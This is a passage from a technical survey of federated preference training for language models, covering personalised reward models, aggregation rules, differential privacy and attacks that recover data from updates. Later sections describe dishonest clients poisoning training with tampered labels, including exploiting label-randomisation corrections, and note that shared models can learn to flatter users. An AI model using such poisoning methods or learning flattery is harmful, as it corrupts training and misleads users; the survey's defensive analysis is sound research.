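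$$r_i(\tau)=\langle \psi(\phi(\tau)),\theta_i\rangle$$

Here $\phi$ is a long list of features from a pretrained model, $\psi$ reduces it to a short list of $k$ features that all users share, and $\theta_i$ contains user $i$'s weights on those features.

Suppose $\phi$ supplies 4,096 features, $k$ is 10 and each of 1,000 users has made 100 comparisons. A user working alone would have to estimate 4,096 weights from 100 comparisons. If $\psi$ is linear, all the users together estimate about 41,000 shared numbers and 10,000 personal ones from 100,000 comparisons. According to the sample-complexity results, which bound how much data the method needs, the error in the shared features shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows. The error in a user's weights depends on that user's own comparisons, but there are only $k$ weights to estimate.

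These bounds require users to be diverse enough that their weights together cover all $k$ features. If everyone cared only about accuracy, we couldn't learn from their comparisons how to represent tone or length. Differences between users therefore help train the shared part. Park and colleagues fit everything to one pooled dataset, but the loss is again a sum over comparisons, so clients could train $\psi$ jointly and keep $\theta_i$ local.

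They also analyse a version that sorts users into clusters and trains one reward model for each cluster. Whether this helps a user depends on how much data that user has. Suppose a user's true reward gap between two responses differs by 0.2 from the cluster's. With 100 comparisons split about evenly between the responses, the user's own estimate has a standard error of 0.20, so the two models have about the same error. The cluster's model is better at 25 comparisons, where the standard error is 0.40, and the user's own model is better at 400, where it is 0.10.

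To combine the reward functions into one, Park and colleagues use a family of rules that satisfy six axioms from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions:

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_N)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

As α approaches zero, the rule becomes the plain average of the users' rewards. When α is large and negative, the rule approaches the lowest reward any user assigns, and when α is large and positive, the highest. Suppose three users give answer A rewards of 2, 2 and −1, and all give answer B 0.8. The plain average favours A, 1 to 0.8, but a large negative α favours B because A's lowest reward is −1.

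| Rule | Combined reward of A | Combined reward of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 2.00 | 0.80 | A |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.80 | A |
| α = −1 | 0.00 | 0.80 | B |
| Lowest reward | −1.00 | 0.80 | B |

All of these rules except the average depend on the zero point of each user's rewards, which comparisons can't determine. If the third user's reward model scored everything 3 points higher, it would represent exactly the same preferences. But A's rewards would be 2, 2 and 2 and B's would be 0.8, 0.8 and 3.8, so A would win under the lowest-reward rule. A developer who wants to protect the worst-served user therefore has to set a common zero point first.

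Users may also exaggerate to sway the result. Suppose labellers report the probability that A is better, and the system averages their reports. If two labellers believe 60% and 30%, honest reports average 45%, but the first labeller can raise the average to 60% by reporting 90%. Park and colleagues adapt a method from auctions, attaching a cost to each report so that honesty is the best strategy. A company could build this cost into its labellers' pay, but it is hard to see how it would charge ordinary users for their feedback.

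### Testing the rules in federated RLHF

In a 2025 evaluation, Srewa and colleagues had each country score a Gemma model's answers to survey questions, then compared four rules for combining the scores: the minimum, the maximum, the average and an adaptive combination. The model had two tasks, drawn from 2,554 multiple-choice questions: predicting what share of a group would choose each option, and ranking the options.

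The adaptive rule tracks how well the model has matched each country and gives more weight to the countries it has matched badly. A country whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. When the countries' scores are similar, the rule switches to the plain average.

A fairness index measures how similar the countries' scores are. It is the average of $1/(1+v^2)$ over all questions, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the countries' scores on that question divided by their mean. A value of 1 means every country has the same score. The table gives the ranking-task results for models trained and tested with a position-weighted ranking score, for which higher is better.

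| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Lowest country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule did best on fairness and on the average score. Srewa and colleagues write that it also did most for the worst-served country, but in their table plain averaging did slightly better. Their discussion appears to quote the adaptive rule's average score, 0.61, as its lowest. The minimum rule, which is meant to protect the worst-served country, left that country with the lowest score of the four rules. The table has no margins of error, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance. When the training reward was a rank correlation instead, the maximum rule did best on all three measures.

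In the prediction task, the rules hardly differed on the measures that compare probabilities directly, and most fairness indices were 0.98 or 0.99. The adaptive rule is the same as averaging whenever the index reaches 0.9, so the two may have been identical for much of that task. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of survey data may be unusually easy to reconcile.

The fairness index has weaknesses too. Two countries with scores of 0.2 and 0.4 have an index of 0.90, while scores of 0.7 and 0.9 give 0.98, although the gap is the same. The index can also be high when a model serves everyone equally badly. One model scored a perfect 1.00 while matching the countries' full rankings only about 28% of the time. Under the average rule, a small country counts as much as a large one because each country is one client. That may be reasonable, but averaging over people would give a different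 result.

### Private parts on a shared policy

Every aggregation rule still produces one policy, so when clients disagree, it won't match some clients' preferences. Personalisation avoids this by letting each client keep part of the model private. *FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) trains a shared LoRA adapter across all clients and gives each client a private output layer and reward layer. Jiang and Sarkar report that it improved average accuracy by up to 4.80%.

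In pFedDPO, clients jointly train the whole base model, and each keeps a private LoRA adapter. In each round, a client loads the shared base, attaches its adapter, trains both with DPO and returns only the changes to the base. Each upload is therefore as large as the full model, whereas FedPDPO sends only low-rank updates. The advantage is that the server never receives the adapters, which are meant to capture each client's particular preferences.

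The theory replaces κ² in the FedDPO bound with a smaller quantity, $\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2$, which measures how much the clients' gradients for the base still differ once each adapter has absorbed what it can. In return, the bound gains a cost for adapters that haven't finished training:

$$16L^2\eta^2E\,\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2+C\varepsilon_\phi$$

Here $\varepsilon_\phi$ bounds the squared size of the adapters' remaining gradients. If an adapter has not finished training, the base learns some of the client's personal preference, which biases the update the client sends.

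The trade looks poor under the theorem's conditions. With every client taking part, the theorem allows step sizes up to $1/(16LE)$, so even if the adapters removed all the heterogeneity, the saving would be at most $\kappa^2/(16E)$, or about 2% of $\kappa^2$ with three local steps. Smaller steps reduce the saving further but don't reduce $C\varepsilon_\phi$. The proof also relies on Jiang's earlier proof for FedDPO, which has its own gap. $\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2$ is smaller than $\kappa^2$ only under extra conditions, such as clients' adapters changing the model in similar directions. An adapter on the attention layers can't absorb disagreement that affects other layers.

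The experiments used the same model and number of clients as Jiang's tests of FedDPO. On Reddit comparisons, pFedDPO reached a gradient norm of 0.02, against 0.2 for ordinary FedDPO, but was slightly less accurate (80% against 82%). On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, it was more accurate (95% against 92%). Jiang and Sarkar measured accuracy on the training pairs, so a private adapter that only memorised its client's labels would also score well.

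They also divided the comparisons among the clients at random, so the adapters had little personal preference to learn. The clients' accuracies on the Reddit data differed by about 10 percentage points, which Jiang and Sarkar call consistent with differing preferences. But with 120 comparisons each, five clients with identical preferences would typically differ by about eight points by chance alone. The measured heterogeneity fell by 85% to 90% during training, but it might have fallen without adapters too. Jiang and Sarkar propose a good test of this but haven't yet run it: compute the clients' gradients at the same base model with the adapters switched on and then off.

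### Inferring a client's preferences

A client can also describe its preferences with a short list of numbers instead of an adapter. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) train an encoder that reads a client's comparisons and estimates a vector $z$ of 32 numbers and the uncertainty in each. A selector, like the one in FedBis, then uses $z$ when choosing between two responses. Finally, the server trains a policy that also receives $z$, so one policy can behave differently for different clients.

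This type of training, called variational inference, penalises a client's estimate for moving far from a starting assumption. If a client has little data, the penalty can outweigh the evidence, and every client ends up with nearly the same $z$. To counter this, the method builds the starting assumption from other clients' estimates and lets each client learn which of them to weight most. It also groups the clients and pulls each group's estimates towards its own reference point. The extra statistics take up only 256 bytes per client per round.

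Koo and colleagues tested the method by giving half the clients only helpfulness comparisons and the other half only harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4o judged how often the final policy's answers beat those of a frozen baseline. The table shows the results for Gemma-2B. FedVPL is a simpler variational method without the two additions.

| Method | Helpful, 10 clients | Harmless, 10 clients | Helpful, 100 clients | Harmless, 100 clients |
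|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | 52% | 83% | 41% | 75% |
| FedBiscuit | 52% | 82% | 43% | 76% |
| FedVPL | 67% | 89% | 53% | 80% |
| New method | 73% | 96% | 60% | 92% |

The method also worked for new clients. In a test with ten training clients and ten held-out clients, it inferred $z$ for the held-out clients without further training. Its helpfulness win rate was 65% for the training clients and 63% for the held-out clients, while FedVPL's fell from 56% to 49%. With an 80:20 split between the two types of client, the method still beat FedBiscuit by 17 points on both measures.

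These are large gains, but the experiment doesn't test opposite labels very well. The helpfulness comparisons mostly involve ordinary requests, and the harmlessness comparisons mostly involve attempts to get harmful answers. A single model can help with the ordinary requests and refuse the harmful ones, as Bai and colleagues' assistant was meant to do. Koo and colleagues also set the number of reference points to two, the same as the number of groups in the data.

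The published formula for the selector is also puzzling. It adds an adjustment to the scores of the letters "A" and "B" that depends on $z$ but not on the responses. For a client with a fixed $z$, the adjustment would favour the same letter for every pair. Swapping the two responses would therefore change which response it favours, so it can't represent a preference for helpful or cautious answers. The code may differ from the formula, or the gains may come from another part of the system, such as giving $z$ to the policy. Until someone clears this up, the win rates are better evidence that the whole system works than that the explanation is right.

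### One starting model or several?

The simplest form of personalisation is to train a shared reward model and let each client fine-tune its own copy. Kim and colleagues found that this shared model can be a better starting point than a separate model for each group of clients, which FedBiscuit's clusters would allow, even when the groups have opposite tastes.

The table comes from a longer run with the 40 simulated clients, this time split into four equal groups with opposite tastes in style. It gives the share of held-out preferences that each client's model predicted correctly after 400 rounds of joint training, before and after fine-tuning.

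| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | After 10 steps | After 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, pooled data | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| One pooled model per true group | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| FedBiscuit's clusters | 69% | 67% | 71% |
| One federated model | 50% | 92% | 95% |

The federated model again starts no better than chance. Clients with opposing preferences about humour all need to recognise it. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that averaging strengthens this shared ability while the opposing preferences cancel out, so each client needs only a few training steps to fit the model to its own preference. Models trained for one group already strongly favour that group's preference and have less room to improve.

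This also helps explain why the pooled model did so badly. Its training mixed opposite labels in every batch, so the preferences may have cancelled before the model learned to recognise the styles. In a dissertation with similar experiments, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, Kim (2026) varied the number of local steps between rounds. With one step, the federated and pooled models did similarly well after fine-tuning, as expected, because the two procedures are then nearly the same. With more steps, the federated model did better. Long local training is normally considered a source of error in federated learning, but here it seems to have made the shared model useful.

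The advantage depends on having every group represented in each round. When two groups had 15 clients each and the other two had five, 200 rounds of ordinary federated training produced a model with 62% accuracy both before and after ten steps of fine-tuning. It had learned the majority's preferences so firmly that ten steps couldn't reverse them for the minority. When Kim and colleagues included at least one client from each group in every round, the starting accuracy fell to 55%, but ten steps of fine-tuning raised it to 92%.

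Their method, FedGD, does this without knowing the groups in advance. It trains several temporary models and assigns each client to the one that predicts its preferences best. It then discards those models and trains a new one, drawing clients evenly from the groups it found. Accuracy after ten steps was between 91% and 93% whether the method looked for two, three or four groups, so it tolerated a wrong guess at the number. Ordinary federated training nearly matched it when run for 400 rounds, reaching 91% after ten steps and 94% after 80, so balanced sampling mainly saves time.

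Several models are still a good choice when clients can't fine-tune, for example because they have made only a handful of comparisons, though a single model suits clients with hundreds. Before fine-tuning, a model for the correct group was right 92% of the time and the single model only 50%. Even FedBiscuit's imperfect clusters beat the single model by 18 points with equal groups and 23 with unequal ones. Ten fine-tuning steps with batches of 16 would use 160 comparisons, which many phone users may never make. A new user could often find the right group with about ten comparisons, by checking which model predicts them best.

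In a dissertation on whether several global models are necessary, Kim also found that clustered models outperformed the single model on the synthetic data before fine-tuning. The single model overtook them within about ten fine-tuning steps. It also overtook federated models trained separately for each true group. That comparison is fairer than the one with the pooled group models in the table because only the number of models differs.

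The results from real people are less dramatic. Both papers used summaries labelled by 34 annotators. After 240 steps of fine-tuning, Kim and colleagues measured 64% accuracy for FedGD, 63% for a single federated model, 61% for a single pooled model and 57% for FedBiscuit's clusters. With 1,700 test comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points. FedGD's lead over the clusters is convincing, but its one-point lead over the single federated model could easily be chance.

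On a larger Gemma model, fine-tuning improved the federated model only from 71.3% to 71.5%, which suggests that these annotators mostly agreed. The synthetic clients, who disagreed completely about style, are therefore a much harder test than the real ones. The two works also share a first author, datasets and much of their code, and the main results come from a single random seed. An independent test with real annotators who disagree would therefore be valuable.

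### Can personal models entrench harmful preferences?

A model that learns one person's preferences can also learn that person's prejudices, or learn to flatter that person. Jiang and Sarkar concede that private adapters may encode harmful preferences that global averaging would have moderated. Koo and colleagues warn of "filter bubbles", in which a model reinforces its user's biases.

Jiang and Sarkar propose monitoring the adapters or auditing them periodically. This is hard to combine with their main privacy feature, which is that the server never receives the adapters. A hospital could run a standard set of test prompts on its own personalised model and report the results, and an outside auditor could visit to check them. A developer has no comparable way to check a model on someone's phone, because a user who wants a harmful model could run the test on a different model.

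Koo and colleagues reply that their method models harmlessness explicitly. But it treats harmlessness as one of the preferences that distinguish clients, so a client whose comparisons never favour caution might get a less cautious policy. Personalisation would be safer if clients couldn't change harmlessness. The developer could let users' comparisons adjust only tone, length and level of detail, and add the same labelled examples of refusals to every client's training. This does more to protect people who would end up with a bad model by accident than to stop people from building one deliberately.

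A shared model doesn't reliably guard against harmful preferences either, because averaging moderates a harmful preference only if most of the weight lies with clients who don't share it. If 80% of clients prefer answers that flatter them, a shared model will learn to flatter the other 20% too, while personal models would at least let those users keep getting honest answers.

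## Does keeping the data local make training private and secure?

Federated training keeps prompts and comparisons on the client, but the client calculates its updates from that data, so anyone who sees the updates or the finished model may be able to recover some of it. Keeping the data local also helps a dishonest client, because nobody else can read what it trained on. Secure aggregation, added noise and robust averaging each address part of these problems, but some of these defences interfere with each other.

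### What an update reveals

A language model stores a row of numbers for each word fragment in its vocabulary. When a client fine-tunes all the weights of some models, only the rows for fragments in its data receive a gradient, so anyone who sees the update can tell which fragments the data contains. LoRA usually keeps these rows frozen, which prevents this, but the adapter's gradient still depends on the client's text.

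A DPO update can also reveal which response the user preferred. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Yangfan Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that swapping the label in a comparison moves its gradient only along one line, which depends on the text and not on the label. At the start of training, the two possible gradients are exact opposites, so someone who knows the prompt and both responses can read the label from the gradient's sign. Batching comparisons makes this harder but may not prevent it, because an adapter's gradient contains millions of numbers and a batch of four has only four unknown labels.

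Researchers have recovered text as well as labels. According to *SOMP* (2026), an earlier method rebuilt whole batches of text exactly from gradients, assuming a curious server. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) instead studied an ordinary client that follows the rules and sees only the shared model before and after a round. Although this client saw only the average of the other clients' updates, at best it recovered 80.2% of their sentences word for word, while earlier methods recovered none in the same setting.

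The conditions favoured the attacker because clients fine-tuned the full model, each sent a single gradient, and nobody added noise. A FedDPO client normally takes several local steps and sends only an adapter, which may make recovery harder. But *TIGER* (2026) warns that failed attacks can understate the risk, because existing methods often fail for technical reasons that a better method might overcome.

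### What the finished model reveals

Even if nobody sees the updates, the trained model may reveal who contributed to it. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, found that models trained with DPO were more vulnerable to this attack than models trained with PPO. They attribute this to DPO's direct use of the comparisons. Their theoretical argument ignores the penalty for leaving the reference policy, so it explains the direction of the difference better than its size.

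Jiang, Xiao and colleagues measured how well an attacker could use the trained model to guess which response a person had preferred. A model that has learned what people like also makes it easier to guess preferences in comparisons it wasn't trained on, so they counted only how much more the guesses improved on training comparisons than on held-out ones. With ordinary DPO, this gap was between 7 and 10 percentage points on three datasets after a single pass over the data. Some of the gap may come from the supervised stage, which in the ordinary version trained only on preferred responses.

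FedBis may be less exposed at this point because the clients' comparisons affect its policy only through the selector's labels. But the server still holds the selector and receives the updates that trained it.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server compute the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any one of them. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have updates of 3, −1 and 4. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 10, clients 1 and 3 on −7, and clients 2 and 3 on 5. If the lower-numbered client in each pair adds the number, the server receives 6, −6 and 6, which have the same sum as the original updates, 6.

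| Client | True update | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 + 10 − 7 | 6 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 − 10 + 5 | −6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 + 7 − 5 | 6 |
| Sum | 6 | | 6 |

The random numbers cancel in the sum. Real protocols draw them from a range so large that a masked update looks random, and let the remaining clients remove the masks of any client that disconnects. FedAvg's weighting still works, since each client can multiply its update by its number of comparisons before masking it.

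This prevents the server from inspecting each client's update individually, but it doesn't hide the sum. With only two clients, each can work out the other's update by subtracting its own from the sum. The client in Shrikanth and colleagues' experiment needed only the average of the other clients' updates. The protection also doesn't change the finished model.

### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the result itself. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

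$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The small number δ allows for rare failures. If δ is zero, seeing the result can multiply anyone's odds about the record by at most $e^\varepsilon$. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that you preferred answer A. At ε = 1, seeing the result can make them at most 73% sure. At ε = 16, it could in principle raise the odds to almost 9 million to one, so the guarantee alone provides very little assurance.

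At each training step, the standard method, DP-SGD, clips every record's gradient to a maximum length $C$ to limit the effect of any one record. It then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients, with a standard deviation of σ times $C$ for every parameter. A smaller ε requires a larger σ, and each step uses up more of the privacy budget.

Training can still work when the noise is much larger than the gradients. With $C=1$, σ = 1 and an adapter of 40 million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 6,300, while the sum of 64 clipped gradients has a length of at most 64. But the noise points in a random direction, so only a tiny part of it lies along the gradient. Over many steps, the gradients add up and much of the noise cancels.

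A trusted server can add the noise once, but a client that doesn't trust the server has to add its own before sending anything. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, so each client can add less noise. Each of $L$ clients adds noise with variance $\sigma^2/L$, and the sum then has the full variance $\sigma^2$. With 1,000 clients, each adds noise with only about 3% of the usual standard deviation. If the server could see the separate updates, each client would need to add the full amount, and the sum would be about 32 times as noisy. The method depends on honest participation, because clients who leave out their share of the noise weaken everyone's protection.

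### One comparison or one person

Differential privacy protects whatever counts as one record. If each comparison is a record, someone who contributed 50 of them gets a much weaker guarantee than the stated ε suggests. At ε = 0.1 per comparison, an observer who starts out 50% sure of any one comparison can become at most 52.5% sure. For all 50 together, ε may be as high as 5, which would let an observer go from 50% to 99% sure of something the comparisons jointly reveal, such as the person's politics.

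To protect a person, the system has to clip that person's whole contribution. This is simple when each client is one person's phone. A hospital that clips its entire update protects its patients too, but the noise has to hide the whole hospital's contribution. With $C=1$ and σ = 1, the clipped updates from ten hospitals add up to at most 10, while those from 1,000 phones can add up to 1,000 under the same noise. Hospitals would do better to clip each patient's contribution separately.

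Privacy methods also differ in which part of a comparison they protect. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that much recent work protects only the label and treats the prompt and responses as public. That works for paid annotators comparing summaries of public posts, but not for a patient whose prompt describes an illness.

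### Randomised labels

When only the label is sensitive, the simplest protection is to flip it at random. Under the rule in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), the client reports the true label with probability $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+1)$ and the opposite label otherwise. At ε = 1, the client flips 27% of its labels. If people choose A 70% of the time, the reported share is 0.70 × 0.73 + 0.30 × 0.27, or about 59%.

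The flip rate is public, so a developer can correct for the flips by subtracting 0.27 from the reported share and dividing the result by 0.46. But the division magnifies chance variation, so the developer needs more labels for the same precision.

| ε | Labels flipped | How a 70% preference appears | Labels needed, compared with no flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 55% | 20 times |
| 1 | 27% | 59% | 5.4 times |
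| 2 | 12% | 65% | 1.9 times |
| 4 | 2% | 69% | 1.1 times |

A trusted collector could do far better by counting the true labels and adding noise only to the total. For 1,000 labels at ε = 1, the added noise would need a standard deviation of only 1.4, compared with about 14 from ordinary sampling variation. Collecting less than 1% more labels would offset the added noise. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) analyses both arrangements for Bradley–Terry rewards. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) proves that, once the dataset is large enough, label privacy doesn't change the order of the rate at which its own algorithm's errors disappear. This result is encouraging for a large federation that can add noise to a total, but not for a single clinic with 50 comparisons.

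Randomised labels also protect people poorly when each person gives many of them. To keep ε = 1 for someone who gives ten labels, each label can use only ε = 0.1. The client then flips 47.5% of the labels, and a 70% preference appears as 51%. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) finds that, for a fixed number of users, the error bound grows with the square root of the number of labels each user gives, so collecting four times as many labels from the same people would double the bound.

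If the prompts and responses are public, randomising the labels also removes most of the privacy case for federated training, because clients could send their randomised labels to a central server, which could train the model.

### Correcting DPO for the flips

DPO on randomised labels learns preferences that are too weak. For the 70% preference above, the ideal margin is 0.85, but training on the randomised labels would give 0.37. At ε = 1, a developer can correct this by multiplying the loss for the reported label by 1.58 and subtracting 0.58 times the loss for the opposite label. On average, the corrected loss equals the loss for the true label.

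Jiang, Xiao and colleagues' PrivDPO method produces exactly the same gradients, although they describe it differently. It keeps the true label and multiplies the loss by a random weight, which is sometimes negative. At the start of training with ε = 1, the weight is about +2.2 in 73% of cases and −2.2 in the rest, so it averages 1. They also make the supervised stage train equally on both responses, because training only on the preferred ones would leak preferences.

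The table shows how often the trained policy's implicit reward favoured the preferred response in held-out comparisons from Anthropic's dataset. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Pythia, 2.8B | Qwen2.5, 3B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 62.5% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | 59.8% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Randomised labels, ε = 1 | 58.8% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | 56.9% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
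| Randomised labels, ε = 0.5 | 54.6% | 58.6% | 59.0% |

At ε = 1, PrivDPO comes within three points of ordinary DPO on all three models. Its lead over uncorrected labels is one to three points, and results vary by about one point between runs. With a 32-billion-parameter model and ε = 0.5, the lead is much larger, at 65.2% to 55.5%. It isn't clear why, since corrected and uncorrected gradients differ only by a constant factor at the start of training, and the AdamW optimiser largely cancels that factor.

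Both methods also reduced the attacker's extra success on training comparisons to less than one point. This is good evidence that label privacy is practical for a large pooled dataset. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues didn't test federated training, and they protect one label at a time rather than everything a person contributes.

A federation would also have to keep track of the number of passes over the data. PrivDPO draws new random weights on each pass, so ε adds up, and eight passes at ε = 0.5 can bring the total to as much as 4. A client can avoid this by flipping each label once, storing the result and training on it with the corrected loss. It can then train for any number of rounds without further weakening the labels' privacy.

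### Does DPO suffer more from noise than ordinary fine-tuning?

DPO's gradient is the difference between two gradients, one for each response. In their position paper, Jiang and colleagues conjecture that this weakens the signal and that both gradients contribute to the noise. But DP-SGD clips the difference as a whole and adds noise once, so the subtraction doesn't double the noise.

A better argument for the conjecture is that gradients from comparisons may be less aligned than those from ordinary fine-tuning, where most examples push the model towards the same format and style. Two responses to the same prompt often share these features, so much of that common signal cancels in DPO. Suppose a batch contains 64 clipped gradients of length 1. If each has a component of 0.5 in a shared direction, they add up to 32 in that direction. With a component of 0.1, they add up to only 6.4, while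 the noise stays the same.

The conjecture also includes a formula for the number of comparisons each client needs, which grows in proportion to $d/(\varepsilon^2\Delta^2)$, where $d$ is the size of the adapter and $\Delta$ is the smallest margin on any of the client's comparisons. All margins are zero when training starts from the reference policy, so at that point the formula gives an infinite number of comparisons. A useful version would need a different measure of how clear the preferences are.

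Jiang and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question. They trained their very small model at several privacy levels, and the results didn't consistently improve as the noise decreased. They attribute this to chance, which is plausible with 60 test comparisons. They also set the noise using a formula for a single release, but training ran for 50 rounds, so the total ε was higher than they state.

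In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested private DPO and PPO on larger models and scored the results with a separate reward model. With DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score was 1.60 at ε = 0, 1.49 at ε = 1, 1.88 at ε = 3 and 1.87 without privacy. They conclude that an ε between 2 and 5 offers a good balance.

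These results should be treated with caution. At ε = 0 the model should learn nothing from the data, yet that run beat the one at ε = 1. By the paper's formula, the noise on each parameter at ε = 3 would be about seven times the maximum length of the gradient for a whole batch. It is hard to see how a model could learn as well with that much noise as with none. Chen and colleagues emphasise that Adam-type optimisers outperformed DP-SGD, but the gap was about as large in the runs without privacy, so it doesn't show that these optimisers are less affected by noise.

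Jiang, Xiao and colleagues got a much worse result with DP-SGD. At ε = 16, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 55% accuracy, compared with 64% without DP-SGD, and training took six times as long. This fits the conjecture, but poor tuning could also explain it.

The conjecture is plausible but unproven, because none of these experiments included ordinary fine-tuning under the same conditions. A fair test would train one model on the preferred responses and another with DPO, using the same text, clipping and noise, and compare how much of its usual improvement each model kept.

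### Synthetic data from private feedback

POPri, a method from Hou and colleagues, avoids sending model updates. Clients instead give private feedback on text the server has generated. The server uses this feedback to train a better generator, whose output is then used to train a smaller model.

1. The server writes 1,800 prompts and has an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produce ten texts for each.
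2. It sends the clients an embedding of each text, which is a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Each client calculates how similar each text is, on average, to its own private text. It clips the list of 18,000 scores to a length of 1 and adds its share of the noise.
4. Secure aggregation combines the lists.
5. For each prompt, the server treats the highest-scoring text as preferred and the fifth-highest as rejected, then trains the generator on these pairs with DPO.

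After the last round, the generator produces a large synthetic dataset. The server can train on it any number of times without weakening the privacy guarantee, because differential privacy also covers anything calculated from a private result.

Hou and colleagues tested POPri on abstracts of biology papers from bioRxiv and on parliamentary speeches from three countries, treating each abstract or speech as one client. The table shows how often an 82-million-parameter model predicted the next token correctly, with ε = 1 for the private methods.

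| Training | bioRxiv | Speeches |
|---|---|---|
| No client data | 60.6% | 68.4% |
| FedAvg with noise | 61.7% | 69.2% |
| Private Evolution | 66.3% | 70.4% |
| POPri | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Client data without privacy | 72.2% | 74.5% |

Private Evolution also collects feedback on synthetic text, but puts the best examples into the generator's prompt instead of training the generator. POPri recovered about 70% of the possible improvement on bioRxiv and just under half on the speeches. Its results were the same at ε = 7, so noise probably isn't limiting its performance.

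The method also requires little work from the clients. With 1,000 clients per round, each client uploads 18,000 numbers instead of 82 million and needs 0.01 seconds of GPU time instead of 4.8 seconds. The server needs nearly four hours of GPU time per round.

POPri trains a model centrally without collecting clients' data, but its feedback isn't human preference data. Each client scores generated texts by how closely they resemble its own, and a hospital's existing letters may not resemble the answers its doctors would prefer. Clients could instead send human ratings of the generated answers. Nobody could read all 18,000, so most scores would be missing, and Hou and colleagues found that a sparser type of score worked much worse. A reward model on each client could estimate the missing scores, but it might pass on its errors.

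The generator must also be able to write something useful. Hou and colleagues give the example of clients whose text is all in Spanish and a generator that writes only English. The clients would have to choose between irrelevant texts, and their feedback could make the model worse for them.

### Tampered feedback

A dishonest client can label harmful answers as preferred or send an update unrelated to its data. Jiang and colleagues argue that distributed systems handle this better than central ones because each attacker controls only its own contribution, but plain averaging doesn't limit the size of that contribution. If nine clients send an update of 1 and the tenth sends −91, the average is −8.2, which reverses the direction of training.

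Clipping, which protects a client's privacy, also limits the damage that one client can do. If the server cuts every update to a length of at most 1, the average in this example is 0.8. Clipping works less well in an app where one attacker can register a thousand accounts than among ten hospitals that know one another.

Robust averaging goes further by discarding or discounting unusual updates. One version takes the median of each parameter instead of the mean, which gives 1 in the example above. But a sincere minority's updates are unusual too. If seven clients prefer brief answers and send +1, while three prefer detailed answers and send −1, the mean is 0.4, a compromise that reflects both groups. The median is 1, the same as it would be without the three clients. That would be the right result if the three were attackers, but their updates would be identical either way. Jiang and colleagues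 give the example of a community that distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation.

They suggest using a few trusted clients to define an acceptable range of updates, or checking preferences against known safe behaviour on selected prompts. They didn't test either idea and acknowledge that neither can identify who is sincere. Trusted clients would also decide whose preferences count as normal. Checking against safe behaviour seems fairer, because the developer can leave tone and length open and test only behaviour that no client should be able to change, such as refusing to recommend a lethal dose.

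Privacy protections can make tampering easier, because the correction that recovers weak honest signals from randomised labels also amplifies dishonest ones. Suppose 90 honest people are evenly split between A and B, and ten attackers always report A. With ordinary labels, A appears to have 55% support. If everyone is supposed to randomise their labels at ε = 1, the attackers can ignore the rule. The honest reports still split evenly, so A's reported share is again 55%, but correcting for the random flips raises it to 61%. At ε = 0.5, the correction raises it to 70%.

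Secure aggregation causes a more direct conflict because it hides the individual updates a defender would want to inspect. The server can't clip those updates or take their median without seeing them. A client can use a cryptographic proof to show that its hidden update is within the length limit, but this takes extra computation, and an update within the limit can still be harmful.

The server could also divide the clients into groups and compare the groups' sums, which helps against a handful of attackers. But with 1,000 clients in 20 groups, each client would hide among 49 others instead of 999. And if 3% of clients are dishonest and the groups are random, about 78% of groups will contain at least one of them, leaving only about four clean groups for comparison.

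The server can still test the combined model's behaviour, since this doesn't require access to any single update. However, these tests can miss an attack that affects only rare prompts. If a test fails, the server can discard the round, but it can't identify which client to exclude from the next one.

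## Can it work without a server?

Clients can average their models without a server by exchanging parameters directly with their neighbours in a network. No organisation collects everyone's updates, but the models take longer to converge to the same parameters, and nobody can observe the whole system.

### Decentralised computing and decentralised data

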